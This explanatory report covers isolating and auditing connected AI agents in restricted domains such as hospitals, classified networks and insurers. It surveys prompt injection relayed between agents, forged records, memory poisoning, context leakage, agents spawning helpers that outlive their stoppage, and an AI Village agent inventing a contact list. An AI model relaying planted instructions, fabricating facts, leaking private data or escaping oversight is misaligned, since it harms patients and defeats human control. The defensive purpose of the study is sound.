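# Isolating and Auditing Connected AI Systems Where Data or Actions Are Restricted

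## What are connected AI systems, and why keep them apart in restricted domains?

Connected AI systems are two or more AI programs that can pass messages, data or tasks to one another, or otherwise affect one another, whether or not anyone intended them to. Many are AI agents, which are language models run in a software loop that lets them plan, use tools, observe the results and continue. A restricted domain is a setting where law, official secrecy or physical danger limits who may see data or take actions, such as a hospital, bank, classified government network or chemical plant.

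Organisations in restricted domains already control what each employee and each program may see and do. A connection between AI agents can defeat those controls without anyone breaking in. An agent that is not allowed to open a file can send a request to one that is, and the reply can contain the file's contents. The two broad remedies are to isolate the systems, by removing the routes between them or narrowing what can pass, and to audit them, by keeping records detailed enough to reconstruct what happened. Both remedies long predate language models, and much of the reasoning behind them dates from the 1970s and 1980s.

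### What an agent consists of

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, describes two layers of software that turn a model into an agent. The harness runs the loop: it converts the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back as new input. The scaffold gives the model access to particular tools and services, often including a memory, which is stored text that the software can give the model again later. These layers matter for security because engineers can set hard limits in ordinary software that they cannot set inside a model. If the scaffold offers no way to send email, the agent cannot send any, whatever the model writes. The harness can also hold certain actions until a person approves them.

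An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task among other agents and collects their results. Some commercial coding tools already work this way, starting worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare outside coding as of mid-2026. But they point out that agents working for different people in one organisation may interact through shared documents, calendars or codebases. An organisation can therefore have connected agents without deciding to connect them.

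### How agents connect

In the simplest kind of connection, one agent sends another a request or a result directly, either as free text or as a structured handoff, which is a message with fixed fields and permitted values. Reid and colleagues describe an AI agent that sorts incoming insurance claims and passes each one on as a claim number, a policy number, an incident date, an amount and a list of documents. Software can check these fields for missing or impermissible entries before the next agent receives them. Free text can contain almost anything, including text that the receiving model treats as an instruction when it should treat it as data (prompt injection).

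Agents also connect through shared memory. If two agents read and write the same notes file or database, one can store a sentence that changes what the other does days later. Because no message passes between them, a check on messages would miss this.

AI systems that share tools or services are more loosely connected. Two agents that use the same booking calendar affect each other whenever one takes a slot the other would have taken. Even a slight delay can connect them. If one agent's heavy use slows a shared database, the other agent's software can measure the slowdown.

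The Model Context Protocol is the common standard for connecting an agent to its tools. The protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host application that runs the model and creates a separate client for each connection. Each client communicates with exactly one server, a program that offers a tool or a source of data. Servers should receive only the context they need and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another; the host enforces these boundaries. But the servers' outputs still meet in the host, where the model may copy a laboratory result from one server into a request to another. A weakness there would affect many systems, since the protocol's software kits had passed 400 million downloads a month by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

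Agent2Agent, or A2A, is a standard for communication between agents. An agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its abilities and address in a standard format. Another agent can look up the card and delegate a task to the first agent without a person arranging the handoff. (In security, delegation means giving another party a defined part of one's own authority for a task.) Google launched A2A in April 2025. The first stable version followed in March 2026 with signed cards, which let the reader verify an agent's identity cryptographically. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back the standard, and Huawei uses it between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps. The A2A project's documentation lists agents' ability to cooperate without sharing their internal memory, tools or logic as a security feature.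 This protects each company's secrets but also prevents each company from seeing how its partner's agent arrived at an answer.

### A hospital and an insurer

A hypothetical hospital runs two agents and deals with a third. Its records agent finds and summarises patient records for clinicians. Its referral agent arranges appointments with specialists and asks insurers to approve payment. The third, an insurance company's agent, decides whether a patient's policy covers a treatment. The patients' records are the restricted data, and the restricted actions include changing a record, booking an operating theatre and committing the insurer's money.

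| Agent | Run by | Data it needs | Actions it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records agent | Hospital | The record of the patient whose clinician is asking | Read and summarise, without changing anything |
| Referral agent | Hospital | Name, policy number, diagnosis, urgency, and the evidence the insurer requires | Book appointments, send requests to the insurer |
| Insurer's agent | Insurance company | Policy number, proposed treatment, and the evidence the policy calls for | Return a decision on payment |

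Now suppose a patient needs a knee operation and has a psychiatric history. The referral agent asks the records agent for anything relevant to the referral. The records agent replies with a full summary, which the referral agent attaches to its request for payment. The insurer now holds the psychiatric history. No outsider attacked the hospital, and each agent used only the access the hospital had given it. In *When AI agents interact*, Solomon (2026) warns organisations on behalf of Australia's National AI Centre that a collection of individually safe agents is not the same as a safe system of agents.

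### Older ideas about untrusted programs

The obvious fix is to give each agent only what the table lists. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated this rule as the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error, and that it shortens any later investigation because fewer programs could have misused a given privilege. If only the records agent can open psychiatric notes, an investigator tracing a leak of those notes can start with that agent.

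The rule is harder to apply to an AI agent than to the programs of 1975. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so its designers cannot list in advance everything a task will require, and they are tempted to grant too much access. Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to minimise the mechanisms that several users share and depend on, since each one is a possible path for information between them. This principle, called least common mechanism, applies to shared memory and shared tools.

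Someone or something has to enforce the permissions. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the work of a panel that the US Air Force had asked how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. The panel's main worry was a malicious user with legitimate access, against whom a wall around the machine is useless. It proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, another program or a device against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does the checking:

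- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it.
- It is small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Anderson applied these conditions to GCOS III, an operating system of the time, and it failed. Most of the system ran in a mode that suspended the memory checks, so the checks did not cover every access. The operating system as a whole could not serve as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to test completely.

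A language model falls further short. It has billions of numerical parameters that no one can analyse exhaustively, and text in its input can change its behaviour, which amounts to tampering. An instruction to the records agent never to disclose psychiatric notes may well help, but it is not a reference monitor. The check has to be in simpler software outside the model, such as a gateway through which every message or tool call must pass. Anderson also saw that connecting computers was dangerous because they tended to accept one another's communications as valid, so a malicious user who controlled one of them might compromise them all.

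Permission checks do not stop a program from passing data it is allowed to read to someone who is not allowed to read it. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could give data to a service program and be sure that the program would not leak it to the program's owner. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. The program can store data where the owner will later find it. It can use a legitimate channel, for example by encoding data in the bill for its services. It can also use a *covert channel*, a route that nobody designed to carry information, such as varying the computer's speed while another program measures it. Such a channel may be very slow, but Lampson noted that a suitable code can send a message reliably as long as the effect on the system is not zero.

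Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would stop the leaks if the program kept nothing in memory between calls. Lampson judged it "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can leak. The workable rule is that confinement is transitive, so if a confined program calls a program that the customer does not trust, that program must be confined too. This is difficult for the hospital, because confining the records agent means confining the referral agent that it answers, and then the insurer's agent, which the hospital does not control. An agent with lasting memory also fails to meet the condition that a program keep nothing in memory between calls.

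Lampson also proposed letting the customer determine what goes into channels that must stay open. In a purchase order, for example, the buyer fills in the price and the seller can only accept or refuse. Where some leakage is tolerable, the customer can instead cap how much a channel carries. A bill in a suitably restricted format might leak a few bits or tens of bits. The same idea applies to a structured handoff to the insurer. A form with six fields and short lists of permitted values could still carry a hidden signal, but it is too small to hold a psychiatric history.

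The remaining idea concerns requests for action. In 1988 Norm Hardy told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the place for some optional output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

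The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and could not indicate which it was using for a given file. Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy*. A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is induced to use it by someone who lacks that authority. The compiler's permission was also broader than it needed, since it covered the whole directory. Limiting the permission to the statistics file, as least privilege requires, would have protected the billing file, but a user could still have had the compiler overwrite the statistics file by naming it as the output file. Hardy's colleagues first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred the *capability*, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and authorises its use. The user would have supplied a token for the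 output file, and a user without a token for the billing file could not have directed output into it.

The records agent is a deputy of this kind because it is authorized to open psychiatric notes, and the referral agent, which is not, can ask it to. Reid and colleagues list the confused deputy among the failures that delegation makes possible, because agents tend to treat the requests they receive as already approved. With a capability, the clinician's request would carry a token for one patient's orthopaedic notes, the referral agent would pass the token along, and the records agent would open only what the token covers.

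### How far one organisation's rules reach

All these remedies assume someone can impose them. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. The tiers are a way of organising the problem, not a measured result, but they fit the hospital's position well.

In the first tier, *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. The hospital can set the permissions of its records and referral agents, choose the format of their messages, log both agents and switch either one off. It keeps this authority even if an outside vendor runs the underlying model.

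The second tier is *federated governance*, in which several organisations accept a common set of rules. The hospital and the insurer might agree on a form for payment requests and on what each must record. The hospital still controls its own agents and can stop sending data, but it cannot reconfigure the insurer's agent, and it can read the insurer's logs only if the agreement allows it. It relies largely on the contract to protect data it has already sent from misuse.

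In *open environments*, the third tier, no central authority governs the agents. The referral agent might search the web for a specialist with an early appointment and deal with booking agents whose operators the hospital cannot identify. The hospital can control only its own side of the connection. Reid and colleagues recommend distrusting other agents by default, and containing and verifying every interaction.

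An organisation's own deployment decisions place it in a tier, though it may not notice. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for dealing with a human customer or supplier changes tier when that person starts using an agent. If the hospital designed its payment requests for a clerk at the insurer, and the insurer replaces the clerk with an agent, the hospital is now running a connected AI system that it never assessed.

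### Isolation, monitoring and auditing

Isolation prevents certain actions and flows of information. In its strictest form, which Saltzer and Schroeder called complete isolation, no information or control can flow between compartments. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the word more broadly in their survey of research on agents, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, to mean keeping user input, tools, the execution of actions, messages between agents and outside content separate. They argue that such boundaries work better when the system's structure enforces them than when they rely on instructions to the model. Monitoring lets people or software notice problems in time to intervene, and auditing lets an investigator establish afterwards what happened. For example, isolation would leave the referral agent with no route to the psychiatric notes, monitoring would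 raise an alarm when it requested forty records in a minute, and an audit would use the stored logs to show which clinician's request led to which document reaching the insurer.

Isolation can block legitimate work, since a referral agent with no route to the insurer cannot get an operation approved. An alternative is to leave the route open and rely on records to reveal misuse. Saltzer and Schroeder compared this approach to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get in but the damage will show. They thought it useful where the owner can make the stolen information worthless, as an army can by changing a battle plan it knows the enemy has seen. They found that computer systems rarely used it, because an intruder can often repair the damage and alter the records.

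A hospital cannot replace a leaked diagnosis the way an army can replace a leaked battle plan. Auditing works better for restricted actions than for restricted data because, as Lampson observed, a program that does its job badly leaves evidence in its incorrect output, while one that leaks data generally leaves no sign. If a system double-books an operating theatre, staff will find out when two surgical teams arrive, but they may never learn that it copied a psychiatric history.

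## How does harm pass from one AI system to another?

Harm passes from one AI agent to another when the second agent uses the first one's output without checking it. Instructions, documents and other agents' reports all reach a language model as text, and the text alone doesn't show who wrote it or whether it is true. Jing and colleagues attribute the failure to systems that treat messages between agents as trusted reasoning by default. The same connection can then carry a planted command, a fabricated claim, private data or an ordinary mistake.

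### Instructions relayed from agent to agent

Suppose an outside clinic sends the hospital a letter about a patient, and someone has hidden an instruction in it. The records agent can only read and summarise, so it can do little with the instruction. But if its summary repeats the instruction, the referral agent, which can send messages to the insurer, receives it from a source inside the hospital. A filter on documents from outside would miss this second step. An instruction can also travel from the referral agent to the records agent, which then becomes a confused deputy.

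*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that a planted instruction can copy itself along a chain of agents. The first agent in each chain read an email, a PDF or a web page, and the others planned, summarised, edited and wrote. Each agent that followed the instruction did the attacker's task and repeated the instruction in its own output. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, the attacks succeeded about 20% less often, but they still reached the end of the chain. A version that did not copy itself rarely got past the second agent. Because no single agent had enough access to steal data alone, data theft required at least three compromised agents: one to read the poisoned document, one to fetch the data and one to write the code that sent it out.

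Lee and Tiwari used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are now old. The best current models usually ignore crude planted commands, at least when they work alone. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), fixed commands succeeded on the first attempt in 0.8% of cases against GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.7% against Claude Opus 5 and none against Gemini 3.7 Flash. Commands that aimed at a wrong result close to the user's task succeeded more often, in 13.7%, 3.4% and 5.4% of cases respectively. With three attempts, the rate against GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 32.4%. At the hospital, a planted command to send patient records to a stranger would therefore probably fail, but one that changed the urgency of a referral would be more likely to succeed.

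Resistance also varies greatly between models. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) tested one fixed attack on agents in three kinds of task. The attack succeeded at most 0.6% of the time against GPT-5.6 and up to 67% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The hospital can choose a resistant model for its own agents but not for the insurer's.

Fewer studies measure attacks that travel between agents. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) built a six-agent system for analysing financial documents and tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 versions of each. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time and attacks through tool outputs 43%, compared with 19% for attacks that a user typed in directly. These rates probably overstate the danger to a current system, because the models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and the paper reported only the highest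 rate among the three for each attack.

### Forged facts and weaker readers

Current systems appear more vulnerable to false information than to planted commands. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested two widely used coding tools, both unmodified. In Anthropic's Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 was the orchestrator and could delegate to the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. In OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol could delegate to the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra. The task was to search a folder of files and choose which of two names answered a question about a fictional event. One genuine record gave the right answer, and one or more forged files contradicted it. Every forgery had two flaws that a careful reader could spot. It was dated earlier than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked the catalogue line that every genuine record had.

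Planted commands failed in every setting where Wang and Mannby tried them. Forged records often worked, but mainly when the cheaper model read them. The table shows the number of wrong answers out of 180 questions.

| Tool and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Cheaper model works alone | Orchestrator delegates to cheaper model | Orchestrator delegates to equally strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
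| Claude Code, one false annotation | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, one false annotation | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

The last column suggests that delegation does little harm when the reader is as capable as the orchestrator. In Claude Code, the researchers could also see what Haiku, the cheaper model, reported back. When Opus 5 opened the five-document forgery itself, it noted the missing catalogue line in all 180 runs. Haiku's reports mentioned the problem in only 96. The orchestrator still gave the wrong answer in 21 of those 96 runs, so both models contributed to the errors.

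These results hold for a narrow range of forgeries. A plain correction notice fooled GPT-5.6 Sol in 172 of 180 runs without delegation, and after Wang and Mannby removed the notice's two flaws, it fooled both orchestrators nearly every time. Delegation adds danger when the strong model would catch a forgery and the weak one would not. They also had to force the orchestrators to delegate, by removing Opus 5's file tools and instructing GPT-5.6 Sol to delegate. The attack did not work in a code repository, where one quick search could verify a claim.

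Patient files are long, so a hospital has good reason to have a cheap model summarise them. This is dangerous if the stronger model that decides on a referral then sees only the summary.

### Honest mistakes that grow

An error can spread without an attacker. Suppose the records agent writes "left knee" where the scan report has "right knee". The referral agent copies this into its request, and the insurer's agent approves an operation on the left knee. Anyone who compares the booking with the approval will find that they match, because both repeat the same mistake.

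Reid and colleagues report that roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination. The figure comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which examined seven software frameworks for running several agents together and sorted the failures into 14 types. In 1,642 records of runs, about 32% of the labelled failures occurred between agents, for example when one agent withheld information or failed to ask about an unclear request. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) breaks down the same research differently and puts the share at about 37%. Both numbers are shares of failures, not of all tasks. The models were of the GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 generations, and many of the failures were misunderstandings that stopped a task without spreading further.

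Wang and Mannby simulated a chain in which an attacker misled a worker agent, which then reported to an aggregator, an agent that combines other agents' findings. The aggregator never saw the attack or the source. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 2.5 Flash were each tested as the aggregator. With an honest worker, the aggregators made no errors in 780 trials. When the worker had been misled, they repeated its error in 751 of 757 trials. The design made a high number likely, because an aggregator that has only the report can hardly detect the error. The more useful result is that errors fell to zero in 780 trials once the aggregators also received the original record, even though the workers were still wrong.

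The form of a message also affects whether a model accepts it, apparently because an orchestrator is more likely to accept the results of work it has delegated. In another simulation, models accepted a false report in 102 of 120 trials when it arrived as the result of a delegated task, and in 18 of 39 when the same words arrived as a message from a peer.

Early errors do the most damage because later steps build on them. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a system with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that system, a flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. In the knee case, a surgeon who spots the mistake on the day of the operation must also find the booking, the approval and the letter to the patient that repeated it.

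### Private context that reaches the wrong party

In the earlier example, the psychiatric history reached the insurer through context leakage, in which information an agent holds for one party appears in its messages to another. Reid and colleagues trace this to two causes. First, developers train most models to talk with a single user, so the models do not reliably keep track of who may know what. Second, free text does not restrict what an agent can include in a message. If the referral agent deals with the clinician and the insurer in one continuous conversation, everything the clinician told it is still in the model's context when it writes to the insurer.

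Telling a model to keep information private does not reliably prevent leaks. Reid and colleagues cite work by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarising meetings leaked private information about 40% of the time, despite explicit privacy instructions. They also cite Yang and colleagues, who found that models become worse at withholding information as a conversation grows longer, so a test with a single question can make an agent look safer than it is.

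Repeating a request may have a similar effect. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes attempts to extract sensitive information from a group of agents connected through the Agent2Agent standard. One request failed in all five trials, but succeeded in three of five when it was repeated up to 15 times. Five trials are too few to establish a rate. Still, an insurer's agent could easily keep repeating a request that a human clerk would drop after the second refusal.

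Small leaks can also reveal more when combined. For example, one message might include the date of an appointment and another the name of a clinic, and an agent that receives both can work out a diagnosis that neither message contains.

### Poisoned shared memory

A false statement can outlast the task that produced it if an agent stores it in a shared file. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work in a common digital environment. While four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look the list up, and that agent created an empty file with the list's name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days searching for it, more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

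A similar problem could be more serious at the hospital. If the records agent stores a note that a patient has agreed to share the full record, the referral agent may rely on it months later. Unless the memory also stores who wrote the note and on what evidence, the referral agent cannot tell whether the note is based on a signed consent form or a misreading.

An attacker can spread planted text between agents by exploiting how their software selects memories. Lee and Tiwari simulated a town of up to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in pairs. The software retrieved the three memories that scored highest on importance, relevance and recency, and a model assigned the importance scores. When the planted text also manipulated that model, the text's importance score rose from about 2 to 10 out of 10, and it reached all 50 agents in about 11 turns. Without the manipulation, it stopped spreading after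 three turns.

Newer models are still vulnerable. In *Bad Memory* (2026), researchers planted harmful rules in an agent's memory files and tested the agent over several sessions. The attacks succeeded 23.3% of the time on average against GPT-5.2 and 40.0% against the later GPT-5.5, with ten trials for each combination of attacks. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 warned the user about the planted rule. In another case, GPT-5.2 moved the rule to a different file without recognising it as malicious, which could help the rule survive a clean-up. These tests involved one agent at a time, but agents that share memory files would all be exposed. Jing and colleagues say that undoing the damage is much harder in a group. The hospital would have to clean the file and then find every agent that had already acted on it.

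### Coordination nobody authorised

Agents can also settle into a joint pattern that no one chose. Suppose the referral agent's stored notes show that the insurer approves urgent requests faster, and the agent begins to mark more requests urgent. The insurer's agent then demands more evidence for urgent cases, and the referral agent attaches longer extracts from patient records. Each adjustment looks reasonable by itself, yet together the two agents have changed what "urgent" means and how much private data leaves the hospital. Reid and colleagues call this kind of process shared-understanding drift. It can start without an error, so a search for the first mistake may find nothing.

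Harm can also spread when agents are able to start other agents. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent without permission for an action might launch and direct another agent that has it. Helper agents may also keep running after staff have stopped the agent that started them. In Paul and Nandy's system, injection attacks meant to make agents request work outside their assigned chain succeeded 26% of the time. There is less measured evidence on drift between honest agents than on the other routes. Unauthorised coordination would be even harder to detect if agents hid messages in ordinary text.

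### How the pattern of connections affects contagion

Epidemiologists judge whether a disease will spread by how many people each patient infects, and the same calculation works for a fault among agents. The number of agents to which a faulty agent passes the fault is the number it contacts in each round, times the chance that a contact passes the fault on, times the number of rounds before something corrects the fault. The fault tends to spread at first if the result is above one and to die out if it is below one.

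Suppose a hospital has many agents, each exchanging messages with four others per round. Each exchange with a faulty agent passes on the fault 10% of the time, and a faulty agent has a 50% chance of being corrected in each round, so a fault lasts two rounds on average. Each faulty agent therefore passes the fault to an average of 4 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 others, and the fault fades. If the hospital connects each agent to six others, the average rises to 6 × 0.1 × 2 = 1.2 and the fault spreads, although no agent has become less reliable. Raising the chance of correction to 75% would bring the average back to 0.8.

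Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, derived a more general version that allows for uneven connections. In their model a small fault grows when

βρ(A) > δ

Here β is the chance of transmission over one connection in a round, and δ is the chance of correction. The spectral radius of the network, ρ(A), measures how strongly the pattern of connections amplifies a circulating fault. It is 4 for five agents that all talk to one another, and 2 for a hub that exchanges messages with four workers. With β at 0.3 and δ at 0.7, a fault would grow in the fully connected group (0.3 × 4 = 1.2, which is more than 0.7) and fade around the hub (0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is less).

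In a chain that runs in one direction, ρ(A) is zero because no message returns to an earlier agent. An error can still reach the end of the chain. If each link passes on an error 92% of the time, the rate Xie and colleagues fitted to their chains, an error has a 72% chance of crossing four links. If the last agent books the operation, an error that reaches it can cause harm without multiplying along the way.

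Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent of six frameworks, two each with agents arranged in chains, around a hub, and in fully connected groups. The error advanced step by step in the chains, spread to all the workers once the hub had accepted it, and reached nearly every agent in the fully connected groups within three steps. Every agent eventually adopted it in five of the six frameworks, including some with reviewers. The fitted correction rates were only 0 to 2.5% per round, so almost any group in which messages circulate would exceed the threshold, though Xie and colleagues treat the threshold as a rough guide rather than a calibrated forecast. They had also put the notice in the first agent's system instructions, which an agent has good reason to trust, so the experiment shows how an accepted error spreads but provides little evidence about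 how easily agents accept one in the first place.

In the hub designs, an error that began at the hub infected the whole system in both frameworks, while one that began with a worker infected 9.7% of the system in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares how much different arrangements of agents amplify errors relative to a single agent. The factor was 4.4 for agents under a central coordinator, 5.1 for a hybrid, 7.8 for agents that deal directly with one another and 17.2 for agents that work independently. Independent agents exchange no messages, so their figure is probably high because nothing catches their errors before the system combines their work, rather than because errors spread between them. The comparison seems to favour hubs, which can filter out their workers' mistakes, but a hub also sends its own mistakes to all the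 agents connected to it. Earlier studies summarised in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) also found that hierarchies withstood faulty agents better than flat discussion did. Moderately sparse connections worked best, since they slowed the spread of errors while letting useful information through.

### Do several agents catch one another's mistakes?

A majority vote among several agents can catch one agent's errors. If three agents each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single agent.

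Real models lie between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using two public leaderboards. The rate was 60% on the leaderboard with 71 models, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Reid and colleagues attribute the 60% figure to a study of over 350 models, but it comes only from the smaller leaderboard. Some agreement is natural because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. An organisation that buys the best model from each of three suppliers may therefore find that their errors are less independent than it expects.

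In the legal test reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the vote did not always select it.

Discussion can reduce agents' independence, because a model may give up a correct answer to agree with others. Wang and Mannby measured this by letting models answer from a source, removing the source and then having another agent contradict them. Claude Haiku 4.5 switched to the wrong answer in 133 of 180 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in one and GPT-5.5 in none. When the source stayed visible, none of the three switched, even when the other agent claimed expertise and cited evidence. However, across 18 models, those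 least swayed by a bare assertion tended to be fooled most by forged documents.

An agent that criticises another agent's plans can help block attacks. *PlanFlip* (2026) studies attacks on systems that pair a planner with a critic. Without the critic, every attack on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 succeeded. With it, attacks on GPT-5 still succeeded 68% of the time on average, while none succeeded on DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B rarely carried out the attacker's goal, but the attacks changed their plans without the critic detecting it, which suggests that the planner and critic had the same blind spot.

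A check also needs facts to compare a message against and the power to block it. Xie and colleagues asked agents to review their own messages before sending them. When the attacker disguised a false claim as company policy or a security warning, this self-review kept the final result clean in at most 19% of runs. Software that compared each claim with confirmed facts and blocked contradictions kept the result clean in about 89 to 94% of runs on average, though those averages also include undisguised attacks. With detection on but blocking removed, only 3% of results were clean, about the same as with no defence.

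Wang and Mannby tested defences in a working tool. Without a defence, the system gave 15 wrong answers in 40 runs. Requiring the cheaper agent to quote the original record cut this to three, and a warning that the files might be unreliable cut it to one. With so few runs, the difference between the two defences means little. The system made no errors when the orchestrator read the record itself.

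That last remedy is difficult in a restricted domain because the agent that most needs to check a claim may not be allowed to see the evidence for it. The hospital can let a second agent compare a referral with the scan report, but this gives one more agent access to the patient's file. The insurer's agent is not allowed to see the full record, so it must either trust the hospital's summary or ask for more private data.

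## What do laws and security agencies require?

The hospital faces a legal question as well as a technical one when it decides whether to let a second agent read a scan report to check a referral. Most of the relevant laws are older than AI agents. They limit who may see information or act on it, whatever the technology, and breaking them can lead to fines, lost contracts or prosecution. Security agencies have also published advice specifically for AI, some of it about agents that work together. This advice is voluntary unless a contract or a regulator makes it compulsory.

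### Classified and controlled information in the United States

Two executive orders, which are presidential instructions to federal agencies, govern most of the US government's sensitive information. Executive Order 13526 (2009) covers classified information, which officials mark confidential, secret or top secret according to how much its release could damage national security. To see it, a person must pass a background investigation, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning that their work requires the information. Executive Order 13556 (2010) covers controlled unclassified information, or CUI, such as tax records. A law or government-wide policy protects this information even though it is not classified. Both orders also apply to contractors through their contracts.

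Some government rules written for people become harder to follow when agents do the work. Anyone who summarises classified information must carry its marking over to the summary. A set of unclassified facts can become classified if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. An orchestrator that collects reports from ten other agents could assemble such a set in seconds, and software that checks each report separately would miss it. The need-to-know rule is also hard to apply to agents, because it depends on a person's assignment. If two analysts with different assignments share an agent with lasting memory, the agent may tell one what it learned from the other.

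The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees both systems, explained in Notice 2026-01 how the orders apply to AI. ISOO (2026) prohibits agency staff from entering classified information or CUI into an AI system that is on the internet, connected to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or connected to any other environment without the required approval or protection. Because the rule covers a system's connections as well as the system itself, on a plain reading staff could not enter classified information into an agent on an approved secret network if someone had linked it to an agent on an unapproved one.

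ISOO also sorts AI systems by how they exchange information with the outside world. An *open* system takes in new data and may change its behaviour as a result. A *closed* system works within a fixed boundary and changes only when its developers or administrators change it. An *asymmetric* system takes in outside information but does not pass the user's information beyond a set boundary. ISOO does not state which kinds of system may hold which information. It advises each agency's security and technology officials to assess a system together.

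The asymmetric design appeals to restricted organisations because it offers fresh information without giving secrets away. But the two directions are hard to separate for an agent, because looking something up on the web requires sending a query, which can contain a secret. The page that comes back can also contain a planted instruction. ISOO's closed category also fits language models poorly. ISOO describes closed systems as largely predictable and lists pre-trained models as examples, but a language model can give different answers to the same question even when nobody has updated it.

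The notice does not cover agents, messages between AI systems or logging. Agencies must find logging rules mainly in security standards based on a catalogue of controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### Patient records and insurance data

If the hospital is in the United States, it must follow the privacy and security rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). These rules bind hospitals, health insurers and the companies that process patient data for them. Their *minimum necessary* standard requires a hospital to limit the patient data it uses, discloses or requests to what is reasonably needed for the purpose. Attaching a patient's psychiatric history to a bill for a knee operation would almost certainly violate this standard.

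The standard does not apply when a hospital discloses information to another healthcare provider for treatment. The referral agent could therefore lawfully send the surgeon information that it must withhold from the insurer. A permission list that specifies only which agent may read which file cannot enforce this distinction, because whether the agent may send the data depends on the purpose and the recipient.

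HIPAA also lets a hospital treat a health insurer's request for information as the minimum necessary if that is reasonable, since the insurer must obey the same standard. But if the insurer's agent routinely asks for the full record, and the hospital's referral agent complies because the request came from an insurer, neither organisation has judged how much information is needed. HIPAA forbids requesting or disclosing an entire medical record without a specific justification, a simple rule that the hospital can build into its software.

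HIPAA's security rule already covers programs as well as people. It requires the hospital to give access only to "persons or software programs" that have access rights. The hospital must also record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic patient data, but it can decide which events to record. The rule requires a contract with any company that processes records on the hospital's behalf, such as the vendor of an AI model, but not with an insurer that receives records to pay for care. The hospital and insurer would therefore have to agree voluntarily on the shared rules that federated governance depends on.

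If the insurer is licensed in New York, it must follow Part 500, the state's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies, which covers customers' health data. The insurer must limit each user's access to what their job requires and review that access at least once a year. It must be able to reconstruct material financial transactions and keep those records for five years. It must keep for three years the audit trails it uses to detect and respond to security incidents. It must also set security standards for outside suppliers that can access its data.

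These record-keeping duties were designed for payments and break-ins. A record could be enough to reconstruct the payment for the knee operation and still omit the messages between agents that led to its approval. In October 2024, New York's financial regulator published guidance on AI and cybersecurity that explained the existing regulation without adding requirements.

### The EU AI Act

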